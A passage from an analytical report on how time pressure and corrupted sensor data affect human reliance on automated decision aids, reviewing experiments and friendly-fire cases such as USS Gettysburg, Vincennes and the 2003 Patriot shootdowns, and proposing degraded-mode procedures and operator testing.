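The measure ignores the direction of the change. If the expert in the example had moved away from the AI and settled on 20%, the score would still be 0.25. Hurried estimates probably vary more, so some of the rise could be random variation. The reanalysis also estimated how much weight the AI's figure and the expert's own figure carried in the final answer. With the countdown, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the expert's fell from 0.57 to 0.50, which also suggests that the AI had more influence under time pressure.

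More reliance did not lead to more reversals of correct answers. The reanalysis counted how often experts' estimates crossed 25% tumour cells, a cut-off that matters for later tests. Of 560 estimates made with the AI, 29 changed from wrong to right and 38 from right to wrong. Of those 38 harmful changes, 19 happened with the countdown and 19 without.

In those harmful cases, the average error was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The researchers conclude that time pressure made the errors more severe, but each group had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

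Despite the harmful changes, the AI reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

### What the newer and mixed results add

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) gives reason to doubt that a rise in reliance means a rise in trust. In the experiment, 129 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. People answered, saw the verdict of a simulated face recognition system and then gave a final answer. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

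| Time to view the faces | Changed their answer | Final accuracy | Relative fall in accuracy when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 14.8% | 79.8% | 31% |
| 5 seconds | 17.0% | 79.3% | 45% |
| 2 seconds | 17.7% | 77.6% | 44% |

People changed their answers more often after a shorter look, but their first answers were also worse, so they disagreed with an accurate system more often and had more reason to switch. Wrong advice also appeared to do more harm after shorter viewing (last column), but this effect was not statistically significant. The system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. In an earlier experiment with easier faces, the same team found the same pattern but no significant effects.

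These results are only partly comparable with Cao's. Hua and colleagues limited how long people could look at the faces but not how long they could reconsider their answers. The faces were also gone by the time the advice appeared, so people could compare it only with what they remembered. People switched to a wrong verdict 33% of the time when they had been guessing and 7% of the time when they had been "definitely" sure.

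Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, also asked for people's own judgement first, and found that a deadline can make people worse at using advice. Their 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice that was right half the time. One condition paid a bonus only for correct answers given within 30 seconds. Among people who also saw an AI-written explanation, this limit significantly reduced both their use of right advice and their resistance to wrong advice. They took about 20 seconds per review, compared with 30 in the conditions without a limit, so they hurried more than they needed to. The effects varied with the type of explanation. People can barely tell real reviews from fake ones, so participants had little evidence of their own.

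Other results also complicate the picture:

- In Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009), *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, people matched missiles to missions with the help of software. They called on the software significantly more often under time pressure, but showed no significant change in how they solved the problem. The pressure always came towards the end of the task, so practice may also have played a part.
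- In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, people accepted or rejected advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. They did so less accurately with 12 seconds than with 25. Showing more of the system's reasoning improved accuracy but did not remove the harm from the shorter deadline.
- *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* revisits a 2009 experiment by Rice and Keller in which time pressure helped. People with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid. People in a hurry followed it, and did as well as the aid alone or better.
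- In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer rejected right advice more often but also resisted wrong advice better. This looks like a shift in their leaning towards "no" rather than better sensitivity. Nobody assigned the longer times, so doubt may have caused the delay.

The evidence is fairly consistent that a shorter deadline makes people's unaided judgement worse, but less consistent about how it affects reliance. The effect on reliance is clearest when the advice comes first, but even then only the larger of the two puzzle experiments found a big effect. None of these experiments fed the aid corrupted sensor data. The researchers used aids with ordinary errors or decided in advance when the advice would be wrong.

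### The West Point cadets

Most of these participants had no military training. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries. All the members of the public had attended university and were 25 or younger.

Each person used the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail to decide whether ten aircraft were friendly or hostile. They had 10 or 7 seconds, and some features were partly or completely hidden in the picture. After answering, most saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

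| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in untimed practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice, according to the paper's tables | 14% | 23% |
| Changed their answer after advice, according to its text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as an estimated share of easier rounds where it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
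| "Rejected" right AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets switched roughly half as often as members of the public in both the paper's text and its tables, although the two give different rates and the paper does not explain why. The rates of 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for the public understate the risk because they include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, about one in 12 cadets and one in five or six members of the public changed their answer to match the AI's.

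Cadets also switched more often when the instructions described the adviser as well tested (8.5% of the time) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). The public switched almost equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Neither group responded much to whether the adviser was an AI or a human.

The researchers suggest that military education may explain the difference, but the two groups also differed in skill. In the practice rounds, the public scored little better than the 50% expected from guessing, and someone guessing has little reason to defend an answer. The statistical model adjusted for practice scores, although five rounds give only a rough measure of skill. The public also answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more familiar.

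The 45% figure for rejecting correct advice probably doesn't measure algorithm aversion. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so there should be about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues count 516, so they seem to have included nearly all of them, even those in which the cadet already agreed with the AI. A cadet who was right, saw correct advice and kept the same answer would count as rejecting it. They acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer.

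The analysis of wrong advice used only the five easier rounds, in which people could check the aircraft against a guide. The harder rounds hid one of the three features completely, so nobody could be sure from the picture whether the advice was right. Excluding these rounds was reasonable, because following advice that you can't check isn't clearly a mistake. But a crew with a jammed radar or a fogged camera is in much the same position as people in the harder rounds, so we can infer little from the 8.3% about how often the crew would follow wrong advice.

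The study also can't show the effect of time pressure, because both groups had a time limit in the main task.

### Should the human be removed?

People with an aid often do worse than the aid alone. In the face-matching experiment, the system was right 92.3% of the time, but the average accuracy of people who saw its answers never reached 80%. They accepted some of its errors and overruled many of its correct answers. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* describes a similar pattern, in which operators with decision aids often fall short of the statistical ideal. If operators make a good aid's decisions less accurate, it seems natural to let the aid decide.

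The argument is strong when the data are reliable and the person cannot check the answer. The face-matching experiment met both conditions. The researchers fixed the system's accuracy in advance by adding six errors to the output of software that had got every pair right. The photographs disappeared before the advice arrived, so people could not check it against them.

The puzzle experiment gave a different result. When timed, people with advice scored 74% to 76%, compared with 70% for the AI alone and 51% for people alone. All the rules and symptoms stayed on the screen, so people could check each recommendation. The gain over the AI came from the half of participants who followed bad advice less often, while the other half did not score significantly higher than the AI.

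Another option, between removing people and letting them overrule the aid, is to combine separate human and computer answers statistically. Hua and colleagues point to research in which this combination did better than either alone. It works only if people answer before they see the advice, and it helps less if the same bad data have led both to wrong answers.

### The break-even point

Accuracy on good data doesn't settle the question if some of the data are corrupted. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time on good data and 50% on corrupted data, while an operator working alone is right 80% of the time on both. If a share q of cases is corrupted, the two are equally accurate when

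0.95 × (1 − q) + 0.50 × q = 0.80

This gives q = 0.15/0.45, or one third. The aid is more accurate than the operator if fewer than a third of cases are corrupted, and less accurate if more are.

The result depends on the operator staying at 80% when the data are bad, which is realistic only if the operator has other evidence. A pilot can look out of the window, and a patient can do a finger-prick test. An officer whose only information is the same false track the aid is using will probably perform worse when the aid does.

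| Operator's accuracy on corrupted data | Share of corrupted cases at which operator and aid are equal |
|---|---|
| 80% | 33% |
| 70% | 43% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 100% |

In the last row, the operator never does better than the aid. Keeping a person in charge then adds delay without improving accuracy.

An operator with other evidence can be more accurate than the operator or the aid alone by following the aid when the data is good and overruling it when the data is corrupted. If a third of cases are corrupted and the operator always recognises them, together they are 90% accurate. A more realistic operator might recognise 60% of the corrupted cases and wrongly doubt 10% of the good ones.

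| Share of cases corrupted | Aid alone | Operator alone | Operator overrules aid when in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94.1% | 80% | 93.0% |
| 8% | 91.4% | 80% | 91.5% |
| 33% | 80% | 80% | 85% |

When few cases are corrupted, this operator makes the result slightly worse, because needless doubts outnumber useful ones. The operator improves the result when more than about 8% of cases are corrupted. Laboratory experiments with a dependable aid resemble the top row, so they are a poor guide to performance under jamming or spoofing.

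The average share of corrupted cases can also be misleading. Spoofing affects many aircraft in one region for hours, so a yearly average of 2% could mean that almost no cases are corrupted on most days and nearly all are on one afternoon. It makes more sense to follow the aid by default and give the operator more authority when independent evidence suggests that the data are bad.

All errors also count equally in these figures. Shooting down an airliner and failing to stop a missile have different consequences, and an organisation has to weigh them separately before it chooses who decides.

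### Matching the order to the review time

#### Enough time for an independent judgement

An operator who has time to judge the case, see the advice and reconsider should judge the case before seeing the advice. An analyst reviewing a building usually has time for this. Before seeing the software's label, the analyst would record what the image shows, when a satellite took it and how sure they are. The analyst must be allowed to answer "I can't tell".

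The operator's judgement is independent only if it rests on evidence that the same fault can't affect. The operator also needs enough time to reconsider after the advice arrives. Cao's results suggest that people who have to hurry at that point tend to keep their first answer, even when the advice is right.

Sometimes the operator can make the first judgement while the system is still working. In the earlier ship example, the system takes 25 seconds to detect and identify the object. An officer who watches the track during part of that time could enter "friendly", "hostile" or "can't tell" before the recommendation appears, and the crew would still have all 16 seconds for review.

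#### Enough time for one check

If the crew has 16 seconds and hasn't already formed a judgement, it should see the advice at once, together with one fact to check. The best fact doesn't depend on the suspect sensor and would be different if the advice were wrong. For a terrain warning at cruising altitude, it might be the pressure altimeter reading.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) provides some support for this. The experiments used a simulated spacecraft life-support system in which an aid diagnosed faults, and operators could usually verify a diagnosis by opening two to four readings. In earlier studies with the same kind of task, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not checked it properly, and only a minority of those who had checked all the necessary readings followed it.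 The people who checked may have been more careful in general, so this doesn't prove that forcing everyone to check would work as well.

Opening a reading doesn't guarantee that the operator takes it in. Manzey and colleagues found that some people looked at contradictory information without registering it, and others registered it but followed the aid anyway. It is therefore better to have the operator say or enter the value than tick a box. People who had never seen the aid fail in training were more likely to accept its diagnoses without proper checks, so training should include some wrong advice from the aid.

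#### No time for a real review

If the crew has only six seconds, they can't usefully review the advice, whether they see it before or after making their own judgment. Someone with the authority should set a rule in advance, while there is time to examine the evidence and debate the consequences. The rule might allow a ship to fire automatically at a fast object descending towards it, but only if two sensors that work on different principles agree.

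The rule also has to cover failed input checks, because that is when the aid is least reliable and the crew can do least about it. A break-even calculation for those conditions can help the designer set the rule. If the aid is right only half the time on corrupted data, the designer might require a different sensor or make holding fire the default. Holding fire protects an airliner but may expose the ship to a missile, so the commander should make that choice rather than the software supplier.

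## Deciding and acting while sensors are failing

A rule for failed sensors helps only if the people on duty know that a sensor has failed. In the Red Sea in December 2024, the watch aboard the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* did not know that the ship's identification equipment had failed, as it had been doing on and off for weeks. The crew mistook two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets for cruise missiles, shot one down and narrowly missed the other.

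The Navy released its 152-page investigation in December 2025. According to Air Force Times, the public version blacks out many of the conclusions.

### The night of the shootdown

The cruiser *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the carrier *Harry S. Truman*'s group but had hardly worked with the carrier. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, and a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). *Gettysburg* also took no part in planning that night's air strikes on Yemen, and members of its watch did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return.

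The times below are in Greenwich Mean Time. The Navy dates the shootdown to 22 December because it was already past midnight in the Red Sea.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Preceding weeks | The identification system and the Link 16 data link fail repeatedly |
| 18 December | *Gettysburg* arrives in the Red Sea |
| 21 December, about 5 p.m. | Aircraft take off to strike Houthi targets in Yemen |
| About 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16 is down |
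| During the evening | The Houthis retaliate sooner than expected; commanders switch more jets to defending the ships |
| Before 11:25 p.m. | The defending jets return; the watch changes; a helicopter lands on *Gettysburg* |
| 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. | *Gettysburg* fires two missiles at two Super Hornets |
| Until almost 11:30 p.m. | The strike group's watch gives no order to stop |

The two people in the first jet ejected just before the missile hit, and rescuers picked them up. The second crew saw the explosion, then another missile turning towards them. They switched on their afterburners and kept their hands near the ejection handle until the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

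### Faulty identification data

Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. On *Gettysburg*, the equipment had suffered from stale data, missing data and data fusion errors. The screen sometimes showed old replies and sometimes did not show replies in Mode 5, the current encrypted military code. At other times, the replies did not match the tracks that the ships were sharing, or tracks appeared to spiral.

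IFF can show that an aircraft is friendly, but it can't show that one is hostile. A missing reply may mean a missile, or a friendly jet whose reply never reached the screen. Let r be the chance that a friendly aircraft's reply appears correctly. Since a missile never replies, a missing reply multiplies the odds that the contact is a missile by

1 / (1 − r)

Suppose that one unidentified contact in five is a missile, so the odds before the IFF check are 1 to 4.

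| Friendly replies that reach the screen | A missing reply multiplies the odds by | Chance that the contact is a missile |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 50 | 93% |
| 90% | 10 | 71% |
| 50% | 2 | 33% |
| None | 1 | 20% |

The screen looks the same in every row. A crew who think the equipment is working will read the missing reply as near proof of a missile, while a crew who know it misses half of all replies should think the contact is probably friendly. These figures are invented, but they show how much knowing about the fault should change a crew's judgment of the contact.

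Navy officials told reporters, including TWZ's, that the fault in how IFF worked with other systems existed across the fleet. They had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in the Aegis combat system.

### Data-link losses

Link 16 lets ships and aircraft exchange tracks. Friendly aircraft also use it to report their own position and identity, which gives a ship a second way to recognise them if IFF fails.

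The link had been back for more than two hours before the shootdown, so the three-hour outage alone cannot explain it. But investigators also listed a problem with the messages that report friendly positions among the ship's deficiencies. A link that loses only some messages can be more misleading than a dead one, because the operator sees a working screen and assumes that an aircraft missing from it is not there.

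When both systems fail, an operator may also mistake the missing IFF reply and the missing position message for two separate signs of a missile.

### Reduced radar coverage

*Gettysburg* had reduced the coverage of its main radar while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before firing. The ship's airborne backup, the E-2D Hawkeye, an aircraft that watches the area with its own radar, was having radar trouble at the same time.

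This may have made the jets look more threatening. A crew that tracks an aircraft all the way back from Yemen can use its history to help identify it, but they have no such history for a contact that first appears close to the ship, as a low-flying missile often does. The published accounts do not establish when *Gettysburg* first tracked the two jets, so this remains an inference.

Unlike the other faults, the helicopter landing was a planned loss of coverage. The ship could have announced it in advance, or delayed it until the jets were down if the helicopter had enough fuel.

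### People who did not know

As the jets were returning, a new watch took over in *Gettysburg*'s combat information centre, where the crew track contacts and control weapons. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. Investigators attributed the error partly to "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

Air Force Times reports that observers on *Gettysburg* also wrongly believed all the friendly aircraft had landed. That belief changes the starting odds in the IFF calculation. If no friendly jet is flying, an unknown contact heading for the ships is almost certain to be hostile, whatever the IFF equipment does. Correcting only one of the two beliefs might not have been enough.

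### The decision to fire

Investigators held the captain responsible. They called the decision to shoot "wrong when measured against the totality of information available", and neither reasonable nor prudent. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that they also found that people across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". "Forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up and persisting when a colleague or superior is making a mistake, had failed.

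The word "totality" matters because the relevant facts may have been spread among several people. One person may have known that IFF was unreliable, another that jets were still returning, and the carrier's controllers that two aircraft were coming in to land. Together, these facts would have made a missile attack seem much less likely, but the captain needed all of them before firing. Investigators said that the captain had little awareness of the situation and that the team was unable to restore it.

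Hindsight may make this judgement harsher. Anyone who knows that the aircraft were friendly can pick out the clues to that, but the crew had those clues mixed with signs of a real attack. Fabey reports in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea region* that the strike group had spent several hours defending itself against missiles and drones. The Washington Times mentions "multiple data points" indicating friendly aircraft but does not list them, so an outsider cannot judge how clear they were. Investigators also blamed people outside the ship and said that action at several levels could have prevented the shot.

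Published summaries differ on how much the equipment contributed. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames poor joint training, backup and cohesion, and mentions no faulty sensors. The Aviationist states that no mechanical failures contributed, but it also describes the IFF and Hawkeye malfunctions. The quoted findings on IFF and Link 16, and the cost of the repairs, suggest that the equipment did contribute. Because of the faults, the people involved were missing evidence, and they treated its absence as meaningful.

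### Almost five minutes without an order

At 11:25 p.m. the strike group's military lawyer noticed blue tracks, which mark friendly aircraft, on a contact that the watch had labelled a cruise missile. Then someone said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's battle watch captain, the officer running its watch, gave no order to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report that *Gettysburg* was firing.

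An order in the third or fourth minute would have been too late to protect either jet, because both missiles left the ship between 11:25 and 11:26. It could still have protected a third friendly aircraft, which *Gettysburg* had targeted but did not fire on. Investigators said the strike group's admiral should have prevented the second shot. To do so, the admiral would have had to recognise the mistake and give the order in under two minutes.

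TWZ reports that calls to cease fire were ignored or unheard. The Navy has a codeword, "Bittersweet", for a possible friendly-fire incident. A codeword saves time only if the person who hears it must act on it before checking whether it is justified.

The choice of order also matters, and it could have been vital for the second Super Hornet. In US air defence doctrine, "cease fire" lets missiles already in flight continue, whereas "hold fire" tells the crew to destroy them if they can.

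### Three older kinds of failure

On *Gettysburg*, faulty equipment and mistaken people contributed to the same error. Older cases separate the two more clearly.

| Case | What was wrong | Evidence against the error | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS *Vincennes*, 1988 | People misread data that were largely correct | The ship's own altitude readings; a nearby frigate's assessment | Under four minutes |
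| Patriot and British Tornado, 2003 | Software classified an aircraft as a missile | The aircraft's later flight path | About one minute |
| US missile warning, 1979 | Training data reached live displays | Direct reports from satellites and radars | About six minutes |
| US missile warning, 1980 | A faulty chip put false numbers into messages | Sensors that had detected nothing; displays that disagreed | A few minutes |
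| Soviet missile warning, 1983 | A satellite mistook reflected sunlight for launches | An implausibly small attack; no confirmation from radar | About five minutes |

#### USS Vincennes

When *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, its captain believed the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The Navy's 1988 investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from the ship's recorded data that the aircraft had climbed steadily since take-off while flying inside a commercial air route and sending a civilian transponder code. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

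Aegis recorded the aircraft's height, speed and code correctly, but it left the identification to the crew, who had labelled the contact an assumed enemy. Kahn and colleagues go beyond this evidence when they say that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. The ship's large displays did not show altitude, so an operator had to read it as a number on a small screen and compare successive numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

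One operator also reported a military code that was not in the airliner's recorded data. The equipment may still have been sending identification signals to the area around the airport and picked up a reply from a military aircraft there. Later analysts suggested a similar mix-up over altitude. The data link had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to another aircraft, which was descending. If the captain asked about the old number, he could have received accurate information about the wrong aircraft.

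"Human error" is a fair but incomplete description, because the design of the display and the track numbers made the data easy to misread under stress. The data in the computer were correct, so a better sensor would not have helped, but having a second person read out three successive altitudes might have.

#### Patriot

In the Iraq war of 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing all three people aboard. The first was a British Tornado, on 23 March. The software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, because its flight path met a very broad set of criteria. The battery's crew trusted the classification and fired. The aircraft's IFF (identification friend or foe) system was not working, and the crew lacked the communications that would have given them a wider picture.

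A British board of inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The crew had about a minute, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board also described operations as largely automatic, with crews learning to trust the software.

The other aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, shot down on 2 April after a false track of a ballistic missile appeared. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, explains that an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" but did not order them to fire. The officer treated this as a preparatory step that could be reversed, but the system was in automatic mode and launched once the launchers were ready.

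#### Missile warning

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters showed a large Soviet missile attack. Staff contacted the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing, and determined within about six minutes that the warning was false. Data from a training scenario had entered the live system. In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip caused displays to show changing counts of incoming missiles, and staff again checked the displays against the sensors.

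These checks worked because the faults lay between the sensors and the screens, so the staff could bypass them by going back to the sensors. That would not have helped the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov on 26 September 1983, because the satellite data themselves were wrong. Only a sensor that worked on a different principle, such as ground radar, could have shown whether missiles were really coming, and real missiles would have taken many more minutes to come within radar range.

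Petrov reported a false alarm before that evidence could arrive. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. Much of the account comes from Petrov's own recollections years later. His judgement was correct, but it rested on an assumption about how an enemy would behave and would have been wrong if the enemy had launched a small attack.

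The missile-warning staff also had more time than the Patriot crew. The extra time, rather than better procedures, may explain why they did better.

### Kuwait: an incident without a published cause

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) states that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot them down during Iranian attacks and that the cause was under investigation.

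Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites unnamed sources who suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter, rather than a ground missile battery, of shooting down the US F-15s. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relays a report, which TWZ could not confirm, that a single jet fired three missiles. In October, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still listed the losses as friendly fire but gave no cause.

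Nothing published establishes whether IFF, a data link or any decision support system failed, so the incident can't support a claim about them. The same applies to the American F-16 that crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that the US military has attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft and is still investigating.

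### Procedures for a crew with failing sensors

#### Announce and log the fault

On *Gettysburg*, several operators knew that IFF kept failing, but the information did not reach the people who needed it. A log entry should record how a fault affects decisions as well as which part is broken. Someone who reads only "IFF intermittent" has to work out the effect for themselves. A more useful entry would be "Friendly replies missing on and off since 14:00. Do not treat a missing reply as hostile. Check with the carrier by voice."

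An intermittent fault should stay in the log after the equipment seems to recover. If a faulty IFF set works three-quarters of the time, it has a 75% chance of passing one test, a 42% chance of passing three tests spread over time and a 6% chance of passing ten. Passing a single test is therefore weak evidence that the fault is gone. The crew can easily test the set by questioning an aircraft whose identity and position they already know, then checking that the reply appears on the right track.

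Someone also has to assess the combined risk of the faults. Suppose a ship has four independent safeguards against firing on a friend, and each fails one time in ten. All four fail together one time in 10,000. If three are already broken, the chance that all four fail rises to one in ten, even though each repair report may describe a minor problem. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote when signing off on the *Gettysburg* investigation that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" within the strike group.

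#### Hand the fault over at shift change

The *Gettysburg* case is the clearest argument for a formal handover. The outgoing operator should state each fault and its consequence, and the incoming operator should repeat both. Operators can come to treat "IFF is down" as routine, and having to add that a missing reply is therefore no evidence that an aircraft is hostile at least makes them state the consequence.

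The handover should also cover which friendly aircraft are still flying. Commanders should avoid changing the whole watch while aircraft are returning, or keep one experienced person from the old watch in the room until the aircraft have landed. Both options keep tired people on duty longer, so they suit a delay of minutes better than one of hours.

#### Tighten the conditions for acting

A degraded mode needs a trigger, a change in the decision rule, and a test for returning to normal. The ship example below is illustrative and is not a Navy procedure.

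| Condition | How to treat a missing IFF reply | What the crew need before firing on an unidentified contact |
|---|---|---|
| IFF and data link tested on this watch | Strong evidence against a friend | Missile-like flight and no reply |
| IFF suspect | No evidence either way | Missile-like flight, and voice confirmation that no friendly aircraft is there |
| IFF suspect, automatic classification also suspect | No evidence either way | The same confirmation, and a person's own reading of speed, height and course |
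| Impact seconds away, no time to call | No evidence either way | A standing rule set in advance by the commander |

The Patriot case supports the third row. When a battery has lost communications and gets no IFF response, the crew have almost nothing to go on except the software's classification, so they need stronger evidence before relying on it. Automatic firing should also require a separate, deliberate action under these conditions, so that readying a launcher cannot start an engagement.

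A former Air Force fighter pilot made a similar point about Kuwait, telling Air & Space Forces Magazine that even if the F-15Es had been flying with their transponders off, attacking them would not have been justified without a sign of hostile intent. That rule suits aircraft better than missiles. A missile's course towards a ship indicates hostile intent, but a jet returning to its carrier may fly a similar course.

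#### Name one independent source

The staff in 1979 knew where to check when the screens showed an attack. A ship's crew should also know before the watch begins whom to ask and on which channel. The carrier was the obvious source for *Gettysburg*, because controllers normally speak by radio to an aircraft that is about to land, and that conversation does not depend on the cruiser's IFF set.

The crew of *Vincennes* could have obtained independent evidence from a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, whose crew were watching the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat. Asking them "Is this contact climbing or descending?" could have exposed the error. Crews need to ask for a measurement, because asking "Do you agree that it's hostile?" invites the other crew to repeat the first crew's conclusion.

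Checking with a single named source is quick, but that source can be wrong too. TWZ reports that the carrier and the cruiser gave aircrews conflicting information. The degraded mode therefore needs a rule for what happens if the answer is unclear or does not come in time.

#### Give someone the duty to call a halt

Permission to speak was not enough in either the *Gettysburg* or the *Vincennes* incident. During the *Gettysburg* incident, several people had signs of a mistake, but the watch captain did not give the order. On *Vincennes*, an officer warned that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain acknowledged the remark but kept to the original assessment.

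One person on each watch, who is not controlling the weapons, should be responsible for calling a halt when a defined sign appears, such as a friendly marker on a target or a pilot reporting incoming fire. Anyone else could also call a halt with a codeword, but only the commander could lift it. This makes stopping quicker than starting again, which is right when the next shot may be a minute away.

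The halt should normally cover only one contact or area. A crew could hold fire on every contact in the carrier's landing pattern while still defending the ship against a missile from another direction.

### The cost of hesitating

A crew can also wait too long. In May 1987, just over a year before the *Vincennes* disaster, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The crew had been tracking the aircraft but never fired at it or at the missiles. The captain of *Vincennes* therefore had a recent example of the danger of waiting. *Gettysburg*'s crew had similar reasons to act quickly, because Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times since October 2023.

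A stricter rule can cause more deaths than it prevents. Suppose, for example, that 20 missiles and 10 friendly jets approach a ship while its IFF is failing.

| Rule | Missiles the crew fire at | Friendly jets the crew fire at |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 98%, so 0.4 get past | 10%, or 1.0 |
| Strict | 95%, so 1.0 gets past | 1%, or 0.1 |
| Loose, plus a quick call to the carrier | 98%, so 0.4 get past | 1%, or 0.1 |

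On average, the strict rule spares 0.9 jets but lets 0.6 more missiles past the first line of defence. If the ship's last-resort weapons stop 80% of those, 0.12 more missiles hit. Assuming 37 deaths per hit, roughly twice the toll per missile on *Stark*, that adds about 4.4 deaths. On these assumptions, the strict rule is worse, because the spared jets would have carried only 1.8 people, some of whom would have ejected safely.

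The third row is better than both because the call adds evidence instead of only making the crew more reluctant to fire. The call requires enough time, a working radio and someone to answer. Its advantage also shrinks if the delay lets more missiles past. With the same casualty figures, the call is no longer worth making once about 0.24 more missiles get past, or just over 1% of the 20.

How much evidence to require before firing depends on the threat. Patriot crews in 2003 also had to stop real ballistic missiles, which leave little time to respond and do not fly like aircraft. A commander could require more evidence before firing at a possible aircraft without slowing the response to a clear ballistic track. But when a false track looks like a ballistic missile, as it did before a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, this stricter requirement does not protect friendly aircraft, and the battery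 needs confirmation from another radar.

### What the record leaves out

Investigators write long reports when an aircraft is lost, but a crew who notice a bad IFF reply, call the carrier and hold fire may leave only a brief log entry. A Navy official told TWZ that more than 30 Navy warships had taken part in sustained combat operations. Without knowing how often their crews faced the same faults and avoided a mistake, nobody can calculate how much any of these procedures reduces the risk.

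Task & Purpose notes that even in the *Gettysburg* case, the military's first announcement mentioned only the aircraft that was shot down. Details leaked onto social media, and the investigation later confirmed the near miss and found that the ship had targeted a third jet.

The missile-warning cases are famous partly because people caught the errors, so they make human judgement look reliable, while the shootdowns make it look poor. Comparing the two groups of cases cannot give a success rate for either.

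A navy could collect better evidence by recording every time a crew suspected a sensor, what they checked, how long it took and whether they were right. The records should include the times when they doubted a correct warning. Consistent labels would also help. Toropin reports that the Pentagon has replaced the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting", so a search under only one name will miss part of the record.

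## Testing the system with operators before accepting it

Incident records leave out most near misses, but testers choose the faults and count every outcome. They have to test how the whole system, including the operators, handles those faults.

A supplier may offer cheaper evidence, either from a test of the software by itself or from a trial in which operators use it with clean data. Neither would have revealed how sharply stalls rose in the first aircraft icing experiment when the aid's advice was wrong. A software test would have measured only how often the aid was right, and a trial with accurate advice would have shown only that the aid reduced stalls.

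Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* for judging the person and the machine as a single system in a particular setting. They also want testers to try military decision support under different operating conditions and tell users where it performs poorly. Their example is software trained to find flooded buildings in aerial images of Houston. It might not work in Germany or Russia, and operators can't always tell that its performance has dropped.

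### A test with sixteen combinations

Suppose a navy wants to test software that labels aircraft as hostile or friendly. The testers prepare four input conditions.

| Input | What the testers do | Evidence the crew can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Change nothing | All of it |
| Stale | Delay the list of friendly aircraft by four minutes | The age of the list; a radio call to the carrier |
| One sensor wrong | Lower the altitude from one radar by 5,000 feet | The second radar; a radio call |
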